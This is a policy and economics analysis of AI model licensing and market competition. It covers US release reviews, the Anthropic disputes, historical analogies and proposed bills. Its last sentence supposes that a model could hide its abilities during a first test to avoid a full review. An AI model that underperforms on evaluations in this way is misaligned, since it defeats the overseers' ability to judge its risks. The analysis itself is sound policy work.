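A company that has captured its regulator can get the decisions it wants, but when officials have more power than the companies, each company has to work out what the officials want and compete for their goodwill. Capture usually benefits an established industry as a whole, but powerful officials can also favour one large company over another, and their favourite may change after an election or a quarrel.

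Officials need some discretion because nobody can write rules in advance for every danger in a new model. Published criteria, a deadline, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal make that discretion harder to abuse. Suppose two developers submit models with identical test results, and officials approve the first in a week but hold the second for further study. With published criteria, the second developer could show that its model qualified. A deadline would force officials to decide. Written reasons would let the developer compare its treatment with its rival's, and on appeal someone else would judge those reasons. The American reviews of 2026 have a 30-day review period but no known deadline for general release, and outsiders can see no sign of the other three protections.

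Dean Ball compared this with drug regulation in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay he wrote while Anthropic's models were off the market. The Food and Drug Administration can refuse a drug only on grounds listed in a statute. It must explain the refusal in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then in court. Ball did not want to copy that agency for AI, but he thought politicians were badly placed to judge how serious a jailbreak was, especially within a few days and while holding a grudge against the company.

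Ball also complained that nobody knew how to qualify for approval. In remarks quoted in Eye on AI's *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026), he said that officials made up the requirements as they reacted to events, and that the rules were in practice stricter for organisations the administration disliked.

Officials have a good reason to keep some of the criteria secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass, and foreign intelligence services could learn which abilities worry the government most. That reason does not justify keeping the procedure secret, including who decides and how a company can respond.

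Uncertainty also discourages complaints. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Other industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them. If companies are afraid to complain, outsiders will hear little about unfair treatment.

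### How a few developers could share control of the market

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Executive Order 14409 could let the White House and a few developers jointly control the market for the most capable models. The developer and officials choose the trusted partners, who may keep a model to themselves indefinitely. The order also directs agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and names no other group.

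Developers might accept this arrangement because they have spent billions of dollars on AI and want to protect their lead. Official approval would also make them look responsible. According to Just Security, companies confident of their influence may gain more from informal deals than from a detailed law. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

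The argument describes what the order allows better than it describes what has happened so far. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its limited launch, and developers usually want more customers than a list of partners can provide. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* predicted that the order would change little because it was voluntary and most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. But it assessed only the order, and officials used a different power, export control, against Anthropic.

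Conner, of the Center for American Progress, imagined a president who held back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps because his family had invested in the competitor. He also imagined officials secretly giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election, but not the other's. Nobody has reported either abuse, but Conner argued that the public might not find out if they happened.

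The closest real case is the ban on Anthropic's Fable 5. Eye on AI reported that many security experts thought the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. David Sacks had said in the spring that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and had praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models.

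Less than two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, which weakens the impression of unequal treatment. The two companies had also behaved differently. Officials had first asked Anthropic to pause its release and failed to persuade it, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic's refusal may explain why officials treated it more harshly, but it does not show that Fable was more dangerous than GPT-5.5. If the refusal was the reason, officials were judging companies partly on their cooperation.

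Companies with access to senior officials can also prompt action against other companies. Amazon's researchers found the Fable jailbreak, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the White House about it. Amazon had little reason to sabotage Anthropic, in which it had invested $13 billion. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Amazon's contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. A small security firm with the same finding would probably have struggled to reach a cabinet member.

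### The "supply chain risk" label

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department began over a contract. Anthropic allowed national security agencies to use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept those terms, and the company refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

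The department had serious security reasons, because soldiers who depend on an AI model need to know that it will work during an operation. Emil Michael, the defence under-secretary, wrote that Anthropic could alter the model and its guardrails. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch". The appeals court replied that the company did not need one, because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

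A customer with these worries can buy from someone else, and the department did. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). The label went further by also keeping the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The department could argue that a failure in a contractor's system would be just as dangerous, but a presidential memorandum in June dealt with the same danger more evenly. It barred all vendors from disabling or modifying, without the government's prior approval, a model that the armed forces depend on.

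Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's criticism. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it.

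On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. It also took seriously the danger of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

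Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covered sabotage and deception but not a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated" a threat itself. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly called the law a potentially coercive tool for the department in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

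On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force in the meantime.

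### Why later requests are hard to refuse

Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other developers know this when officials ask them for something. Suppose the White House asks a developer to delay a launch by two weeks, which would cost $50 million. The request has no legal force, and officials don't need to mention a penalty. But if the developer sees a 5% chance that refusing will lead to a penalty costing $2 billion, the expected cost of refusing is $100 million, so it agrees to the delay.

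The prospect of winning in court is of limited help to a company. Anthropic waited almost six months for Judge Lin's judgment and then lost the parallel case. The appeals court also held that the department could exclude the company before hearing its objections, because the matter was urgent. Anthropic did receive the department's supporting documents and could ask Hegseth to reconsider, which is more than the release reviews are known to offer.

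A company can gain when a rival refuses a government request. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract to supply AI for classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic. OpenAI may have won that contract on merit, but a developer that refuses officials has to consider which competitor will agree instead.

The Defense Department was a customer, while the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and no public evidence shows that the contract dispute caused the ban on Fable. But Hegseth celebrated the ban, writing that it proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. That gave other developers reason to fear that a dispute with one department could lead another to act against them.

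### Credit rating agencies

For decades, American securities regulators informally chose which credit rating agencies to approve. These agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use their ratings in its rule on how much capital brokers must hold. Only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" counted, and Moody's, S&P and Fitch received that status immediately, as the economist Lawrence White recounted in the magazine *Regulation* (2007). Bank and insurance regulators later adopted the same designation, which made it more valuable.

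Other rating agencies had to ask the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff promised not to recommend action against brokers who relied on that agency's ratings. The staff looked for agencies that the main users of ratings nationwide considered credible, but the SEC acknowledged that its rules did not define what counted as a recognised agency and that it had no formal way to monitor the agencies it had recognised. This put new agencies in a difficult position, because the staff wanted to see that investors used an agency's ratings, but investors had less reason to use ratings that regulators ignored.

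According to the SEC, its staff had recognised nine credit rating agencies in all by 2005, but several had merged during the 1990s. Rating and Investment Information, a Japanese agency, complained in its *Written Statement* (2002) that the only three still recognised were the same three as in 1975. It wanted a formal process that judged agencies on the quality of their work instead of their fame.

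The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced the letters, which critics had said lacked transparency, with a registration system, as the SEC's *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies* (2007) explains. The SEC now has 90 days to register an applicant or begin proceedings to refuse it, in which case it must tell the applicant the grounds and offer a hearing. The new system still favoured the incumbents in one respect. Applicants had to provide statements from large investors who had used their ratings for at least three years, but *15 USC 78o7* exempts agencies that already had a letter.

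More credit rating agencies joined after the reform, but six years later the largest three still accounted for 96% of all ratings, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). By 2019 smaller agencies had gained ground for some kinds of debt, but S&P alone still had almost half of all outstanding ratings. SecFilingData's *Form NRSRO-CE Filings* shows that ten agencies filed annual certifications in March 2026.

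Fairer rules alone did not undo the concentration, because investors knew the three big agencies and borrowers wanted ratings from agencies that investors knew. The SEC's letters were not the only cause, since the three agencies were already established in 1975. Nobody can say how large their share would be if the process had been open from the start.

AI changes faster than bond rating, so a new developer with a much better model might overtake approved companies within a year. But the advantage of early approval could become harder to overcome if other institutions began to rely on that approval, as bank and insurance regulators relied on the SEC's list. For example, insurers might charge a hospital more if its AI model had not been through federal review. Opening the reviews to more developers later would not immediately win back the customers they had lost.

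### How to test for favouritism

Officials who favour one company might approve its models sooner than a comparable rival's, attach lighter conditions to them or refuse them less often. The public record contains only a few such cases.

| Model | What officials did | Known delay | Known condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Imposed export controls after release | 18 days until officials lifted the controls | A new safety filter, which the government tested |
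| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | 13 days | About 20 approved organisations first |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | None reported | None reported |

The figure for Fable uses the dates in Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Officials had eased some of the restrictions on Anthropic a few days earlier but kept Fable blocked, and PYMNTS reported that they did not explain why.

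These cases do not prove favouritism, because the models differed. Fable was already on sale with a known jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 had not been released. A fair test would compare the number of days from submission to decision for models with similar abilities and safeguards. It would also include models that a company withdrew or never submitted after an official informally told the company they would fail, because the record might otherwise contain no refusals.

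Even good data would take time to provide convincing evidence of favouritism. Suppose two rivals each submit four models, matched in pairs, and the company that recently criticised the president waits longer for approval every time. If chance alone decided who waited longer, that would happen one time in 16. The pattern would justify an investigation but would not prove favouritism. Officials' written reasons would help to show whether it had occurred, especially if they had accepted a weakness in one company's model but rejected the same weakness in the other's.

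Officials hold nearly all of this information. Each developer knows its own dates and conditions but may not know what officials asked of its rivals. A company that depends on officials' goodwill also has reason to keep its complaints private. Several senators have written to the administration asking for details of the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

The SEC's *2017 Annual Report on NRSROs* explains that the 2006 Act requires the SEC to report each year on which rating agencies applied for registration, what it did with their applications and how much competition there is. A similar report on AI could list each developer's submissions, waiting times, conditions and refusals without revealing how any model works. The test scores needed to identify comparable models would probably have to stay classified, so auditors with security clearance would have to do that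 part of the comparison.

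## How licensing changes the number of competitors

Even if officials treated every applicant alike, getting a licence would take money and time, and some companies would not have enough of either. The number that dropped out would depend on how much the licence cost compared with everything else a developer must spend before its first sale.

### A model of entry

Economists often use a model based on the work of Antoine Augustin Cournot to study how licensing changes the number of competitors. In the model, identical companies sell the same product, and each decides how much to sell given what the others are selling. Each company first pays a fixed cost, F, which for an AI developer is mostly the cost of training. In the simplest version, each of n companies earns S/(n + 1)² before subtracting F, where S measures the size of the market. Earnings fall with the square because a new competitor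 lowers both the price and the amount each company sells.

Companies keep entering until the next one could not cover its fixed cost. The number in the market is therefore:

n = (the whole-number part of √(S/F)) − 1

Suppose that at the frontier S is 900 and the fixed cost F is 20. Five developers earn 900/36, or 25 each, which covers the fixed cost. A sixth would reduce everyone's earnings to about 18, so it stays out. A licence that costs 1 raises the fixed cost to 21. Five developers can still cover that, so the number stays at five.

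A separate market for small developers, where S is 45 and F is 1, also supports five companies, each earning 1.25. The same licence doubles their fixed cost to 2. Four companies would earn only 1.8 each, too little to cover that cost, while three would earn about 2.8 each. The number of companies therefore falls from five to three.

Which developers are hurt therefore depends on the threshold for needing a licence. Both markets keep five companies if only frontier developers need one, but two small developers disappear if everyone does.

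The three remaining small developers each make a profit of about 0.8 after paying for the licence, up from 0.25 without it, because customers now pay more. A small developer that is confident of surviving could therefore support the rule, much as Stigler's theory predicts. The frontier developers each lose 1 in their own market, but they could gain if customers of the small developers that left the market switched to them.

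A licence might also make the market larger, for example if hospitals bought more AI because they trusted approved models. For all five small developers to survive, S would have to rise by 60%, from 45 to 72.

The model is least realistic about companies that have already entered the market. A developer cannot recover what it has spent on training, so it will keep selling as long as its revenue covers its running costs and the licence. Licensing may therefore harm competition first by deterring new companies, and companies that were never started are hard to count.

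### Licence costs and training costs

Real training costs vary about as much as the fixed costs in the example. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. The ratio is about 20 to 1, so each unit in the example can stand for $5 million. The table shows how many developers would remain at different hypothetical licence costs.

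| Licence cost per developer | Frontier developers | Small developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| $1 million | 5 | 5 |
| $2 million | 5 | 4 |
| $5 million | 5 | 3 |
| $30 million | 4 | 1 |

The number of small developers starts to fall when a licence costs more than $1.25 million, and the number of frontier developers starts to fall when it costs more than $25 million. The exact figures mean little because the market sizes are invented, but the large gap between them comes from the difference in training costs between the two groups.

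The $5 million figure for DeepSeek excludes the cost of the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but argue that anyone can train a similar model for about that price now that the research exists. If a small developer still needs expensive research of its own, a licence is a smaller share of its costs than the table implies. The share is also shrinking at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and $5 million is 0.5% of that.

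The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even if they cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be less than 1% of its revenue. A developer that spends $5 million on training would almost certainly also fall below the law's computing threshold, so the law is unlikely to have the effect shown in the last column.

Tim Wu argued in 2023 that a licence is a heavier burden for a start-up that cannot afford the lawyers and experts an established company has. In *Old Moats for New Models*, an economic analysis of competition in generative AI, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect established companies with proven safety systems to have advantages in efficiency and credibility.

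### The cost of waiting

Suppose a developer's new model is 120 days ahead of its rivals, which already have products on sale. One rival will match the new model on day 120. If only the new model has to go through a 30-day review, the developer loses a quarter of its lead. If the rival's matching model must also wait 30 days, customers get both models a month later, but the lead is still 120 days.

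The August framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, so a closed developer whose nearest competitor is open-weight would lose part of its lead while its own model is under review. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open models are about six months behind the frontier. A 30-day review would be a sixth of that lead, and the 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 is about 7% of it.

In the entry model, delay can reduce the number of developers more than a fee does. If delay reduced the earnings of each of the five frontier developers by a quarter, each would earn 18.75 instead of 25, which is less than its fixed cost of 20. The market would then support only four developers, even if the licence were free. This assumes that a developer earns everything during its lead. Real developers also earn something afterwards, so they would lose less than a quarter.

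Waiting for a licence review is hardest for a company with nothing else to sell. An established developer can keep selling its previous model during the review. A start-up that spends $10 million a month on staff and computing would lose that amount in a 30-day review, about twice what DeepSeek spent on training V3. Investors can plan for that loss if the review period is fixed, but they may refuse to fund the company if the review could last six months.

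### Falling costs under a fixed threshold

Several rules apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose that much computing costs $100 million today and its price falls by 30% a year. It would cost about $34 million after three years and $17 million after five. Companies that legislators did not intend to cover could then afford to train models above the threshold, and would need a licence for models that had become ordinary.

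Better training methods have the opposite effect, because developers need less computing to reach the same ability. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training costs halve every eight months. If that decline came entirely from using less computing, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years. It would have the same abilities but no longer need a licence. A fixed threshold can therefore burden small developers while missing models as dangerous as those it was meant to cover.

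### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer could not comply with a licence that required the ability to withdraw a model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. It could comply with a licence that required only tests before release, although the tests would have to account for users who remove the safeguards.

Legislators would also have to decide whether companies that adapt an open-weight model need their own licences. Suppose 200 companies each spend $50,000 adapting the same model for uses such as legal research or customer service. They can carry on if the original developer's licence covers them, but if each needs a licence costing $100,000, most will probably stop or buy a closed model instead.

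Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant, such as Meta, that released its models to weaken its rivals. Smaller companies could then build on those models without paying to train their own. A licence that prohibited open release would prevent this.

American licensing would also have limited reach. A Chinese official said people around the world had downloaded China's open-source models more than 10 billion times, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). One user can download a model many times, so this is not a count of users. If licensing stopped only American companies from releasing open-weight models, Chinese developers would have fewer competitors.

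### Europe's privacy law

Other industries offer some evidence of what happens to competition after a new rule. On 25 May 2018, the European Union began to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how companies use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on vendors of website services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. They visited more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

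A week after enforcement began, the average website had cut its number of vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Most of the cuts came within days of the deadline. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, so the market became more concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, rose from 146 to 171 for all vendors together and from 348 to 436 in advertising. The index adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares and runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped one of them, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

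The GDPR did not require these vendors to get a licence. Websites may have dropped small vendors because they thought the large ones offered better products or less legal risk. The increase in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused it. AI customers could do the same. A bank might stop using an unreviewed model because its lawyers are nervous, even if the law allows the bank to use it.

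By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued few fines that year, and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could safely ignore parts of the law. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, so the sudden change in the first week is stronger evidence of the law's effect than the later recovery. An AI company would find a licence harder to ignore, because officials would notice if it launched a major model without one.

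### Medical devices

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of medical device spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than later entrants. She estimated the cost of a delay this long at no less than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, an early version of the work put the delay at 16–21% of the time the first company had the market to itself.

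The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in approval times between pioneers and later entrants. Approval times fell substantially when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published objective guidelines. Stern (2014), the early version of the paper, estimated the reduction for later entrants at about 40%. A plausible explanation is that officials work out what evidence they want while reviewing the pioneer's device, so later applicants know what to send. If AI licensing worked like this, the companies already at the frontier would face the longest reviews, and newcomers would benefit from their experience. This is evidence against the claim that licensing always favours incumbents.

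But small companies were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets, which is consistent with delay doing more harm to companies that are short of money. A small AI developer might easily get approval for a familiar kind of model but be unable to afford the review of a new kind. The advantage for later entrants also depends on officials publishing what they have learned. Under the unpublished American framework, a newcomer may know less about the requirements than a company that has already been through a review.

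*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of medical device that the FDA had deregulated with types it had not. Deregulation led to more and better new technologies, with the largest gains among small and inexperienced companies. More companies entered the market, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. This is better evidence that the cost of regulation itself kept companies out than the privacy study provides, because Rogers had a comparison group.

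A licence that reduces the number of entrants can still be worthwhile if buyers learn something useful from the required tests. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compares medical device regulation in the United States with that in the European Union, which required less testing before sale. More testing raised the cost of entry and delayed new products, but it also reduced buyers' uncertainty about quality. In the paper's economic model, the American rules were about as strict as they should be, and Europe would have gained from more testing. An AI licence could have a similar benefit if buyers learned the test results.

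### China's filing system

Since 2023, China has required companies to file public generative AI services with the government before launch if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company applies through a local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and completes the filing with the national office. A company whose app only calls a model that has already been filed can register locally instead.

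The paperwork includes a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and banks of test questions the model should refuse, according to the website Tech Jacks Solutions. A 2024 Chinese safety standard, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, names more than 30 risks. Some are familiar elsewhere, such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, while others concern how a model answers questions about China's history and political system.

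Experts disagree about whether China's AI rules amount to registration or licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, who reported that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local officials. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. Both may have been right, since they may have been describing different companies or different months. ChinaTalk interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing.

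In February 2026, officials in Beijing said one-on-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is twice the American review period. Some companies pay for help, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a cottage industry of online vendors that offer to guide them through filing.

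The number of approved services has nevertheless grown quickly. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, the 2025 figure from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

| Date | Services filed, in total | Added since the previous date |
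|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 238 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 446 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 |

Another 955 apps and functions that use filed models had registered locally by the end of October 2026.

The list includes services from well-known developers such as DeepSeek and Baidu, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Foreign companies can also complete filings. Apple did so in November 2026, extending its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai. But many of the approved services do not come from companies that train models from scratch. Of the 201 services filed in Beijing by early January 2026, 92 used models their companies had developed and 109 used adapted versions of models already on file, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks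 First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). Eighty of the 201 served a particular industry.

China requires approval before launch and still admits hundreds of services a year. The regulator's totals don't show how many would have launched without the requirement, because they leave out companies that were refused, gave up or never applied. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reported 55,000 newly established generative AI companies in those six months, far more than the number of filings. The rule did not necessarily shut the others out, since many may use someone else's model or sell only to businesses.

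Customers do not necessarily divide their business evenly among approved services, even when the list is long. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, had more than 382 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to Cao's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026). Dividing the first figure by the second would not give Doubao's market share, because the dates differ and many people use several services, but Doubao clearly reaches a large part of the market.

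Some developers also helped write the requirements. The final version of the safety standard, also translated by CSET, lists the AI companies 01.AI and MiniMax among the organisations behind it. They therefore knew early what later applicants would have to do, though this does not prove that they made the standard harder for competitors. An American licence for frontier models might cost much more than a Chinese filing, because tests for dangerous abilities need scarce experts and a lot of computing.

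### Chips, capital, data and distribution

AI markets can become concentrated even without licensing. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) identified four things large technology companies can use to hold back competitors: computing power, data, access to models and the channels that bring products to customers. For example, a company that owns a popular web browser can make its own AI model the default. Computing power alone can cost far more than a licence. Azoulay and colleagues noted that Meta planned to have 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. A $5 million licence would add 0.05% to that cost.

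Azoulay and colleagues argued that patents and secrecy would not keep competitors out for long, because knowledge of how to build models spreads. They expected a few companies to dominate anyway by controlling the other things a developer needs, including computing power, private data, safety procedures and the means of serving millions of users. They expected newcomers mostly to build applications on the large companies' models, much as developers build apps for smartphones. They also warned that strict safety requirements might strengthen the leaders further.

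The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. A company spends a lot to train a model but little to answer each additional question, so its average cost falls as it gains customers. Those customers also produce data that could improve the model and attract more customers.

Goldstein and Salib disagree on both points. They argue that the number of competitors depends on the cost of training compared with the size of the market. By their rough figures, a company that spends $1 billion training a model and $5 billion running it can bring in more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several companies. Competitors can also train a model nearly as good a few months later, for much less. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable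 answers, so the extra data from having the most users helps a company less.

They also cite recent history. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017 and had far more money and computing power than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its best public model in January 2025, and $1.25 for a better one in August. Google's case is good evidence that a strong incumbent can lose its lead. The price cut is weaker evidence of competition, because even a monopolist may cut prices when its costs fall.

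The two sides are partly describing different markets. Goldstein and Salib consider only the market for general-purpose models and exclude chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated. They also count only about four companies at the frontier. Their case is strongest for models slightly behind the frontier, where a newcomer needs much less computing power.

Having only a few companies at the frontier may not be a problem. A developer that expects rivals to catch up immediately has little reason to spend billions on a better model, but a developer with no competitors also has little reason to improve. Corrigan likewise describes competition as encouraging innovation up to a point and then discouraging it. A licence that reduced the number of frontier developers from five to four might therefore do little harm, provided that developers behind the leader could still catch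 up.

If Goldstein and Salib are right, the companies that follow the leading developers provide much of the competition, and they are the most likely to drop out when a licence is expensive because they spend little on training. A badly designed licence could then concentrate a market that the technology alone would not. If Azoulay and colleagues are right, a few companies will dominate with or without a licence, and exempting small developers would preserve competition mainly in applications.

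Researchers could separate the effect of a licence from these other causes by comparing developers just above the licensing threshold with those just below it, before and after the requirement takes effect. Both groups would face similar chip prices and similar difficulty reaching customers. If many developers began to stay just below the threshold, that would suggest they found the licence burdensome.

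## How licences could be designed to keep the market open

Getting a licence might take a developer a few weeks and a small fee, or half a year and most of its savings. The difference depends on choices legislators make when they write the law, such as who needs a licence, how long officials may take to decide and who pays for the tests.

Three bills in Congress make these choices differently. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the day before. The July version of the older FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill without the formal support of her Republican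 partner, Jay Obernolte.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows where they differ.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers need approval | No licence, though officials can block a model | Officials test the model and can block it |
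| Safety standards | Developers must satisfy the regulator | No binding federal standards | Binding federal standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | The regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow |

MONITOR would favour developers that can keep selling an older model while they wait for approval. FRONTIER would be easier on newcomers but relies more on the quality of the private testers. The SAFE AI draft would give officials the most knowledge of each model and suit companies large enough to host a team of evaluators.

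### Which companies and models need a licence

If the law licenses companies, an approved developer can release its next model at once, while a newcomer has to wait for its first licence. A developer that releases many models also pays less for each. At $4 million a year, a company with eight new models pays $500,000 per model, while a start-up with one pays the full $4 million. But a company licence covers things that a test of one model would miss, such as security against theft. Legislators could keep most of that benefit by giving newcomers a provisional licence for a single model and inspecting the whole company only as it grows.

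A model licence treats every release alike, but developers change their models constantly, so the law has to define which changes need a new review. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which covers the June discussion draft that FRONTIER came from, lists "material modification" as a defined term. A broad definition could discourage a company from making weekly fixes to small safety faults. A narrow one could let a developer get approval for a weak model and then retrain it into a much stronger one without another review.

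In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should cover large developers based on characteristics of the company, such as its spending on AI research, rather than the amount of computing one model used. Officials could then examine a developer's security, internal use of AI and management together, and small companies would be exempt.

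Licensing only developers that spend above a threshold could miss dangerous models, because a small company can also build a model that helps an attacker with a virus, especially if it starts from another developer's model. Legislators could add a narrow duty for unlicensed developers, such as testing their models for biological and hacking abilities, without requiring the rest of the company inspection.

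Spending is at least a better measure than revenue. A revenue threshold would not have covered Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up founded in 2024 that raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

A computing threshold is easy to check before training starts, but it catches harmless models along with dangerous ones. Officials could use it to decide which models need a cheap first test, then require a full review only of those that show a dangerous ability. If the first test costs $50,000, a full review costs $2 million and one model in ten needs the full review, the average cost is $250,000 per model. The saving would go mostly to small developers whose models are large but harmless. The first test would have to be hard to fool, though, because a model that hid its abilities would escape the full review.

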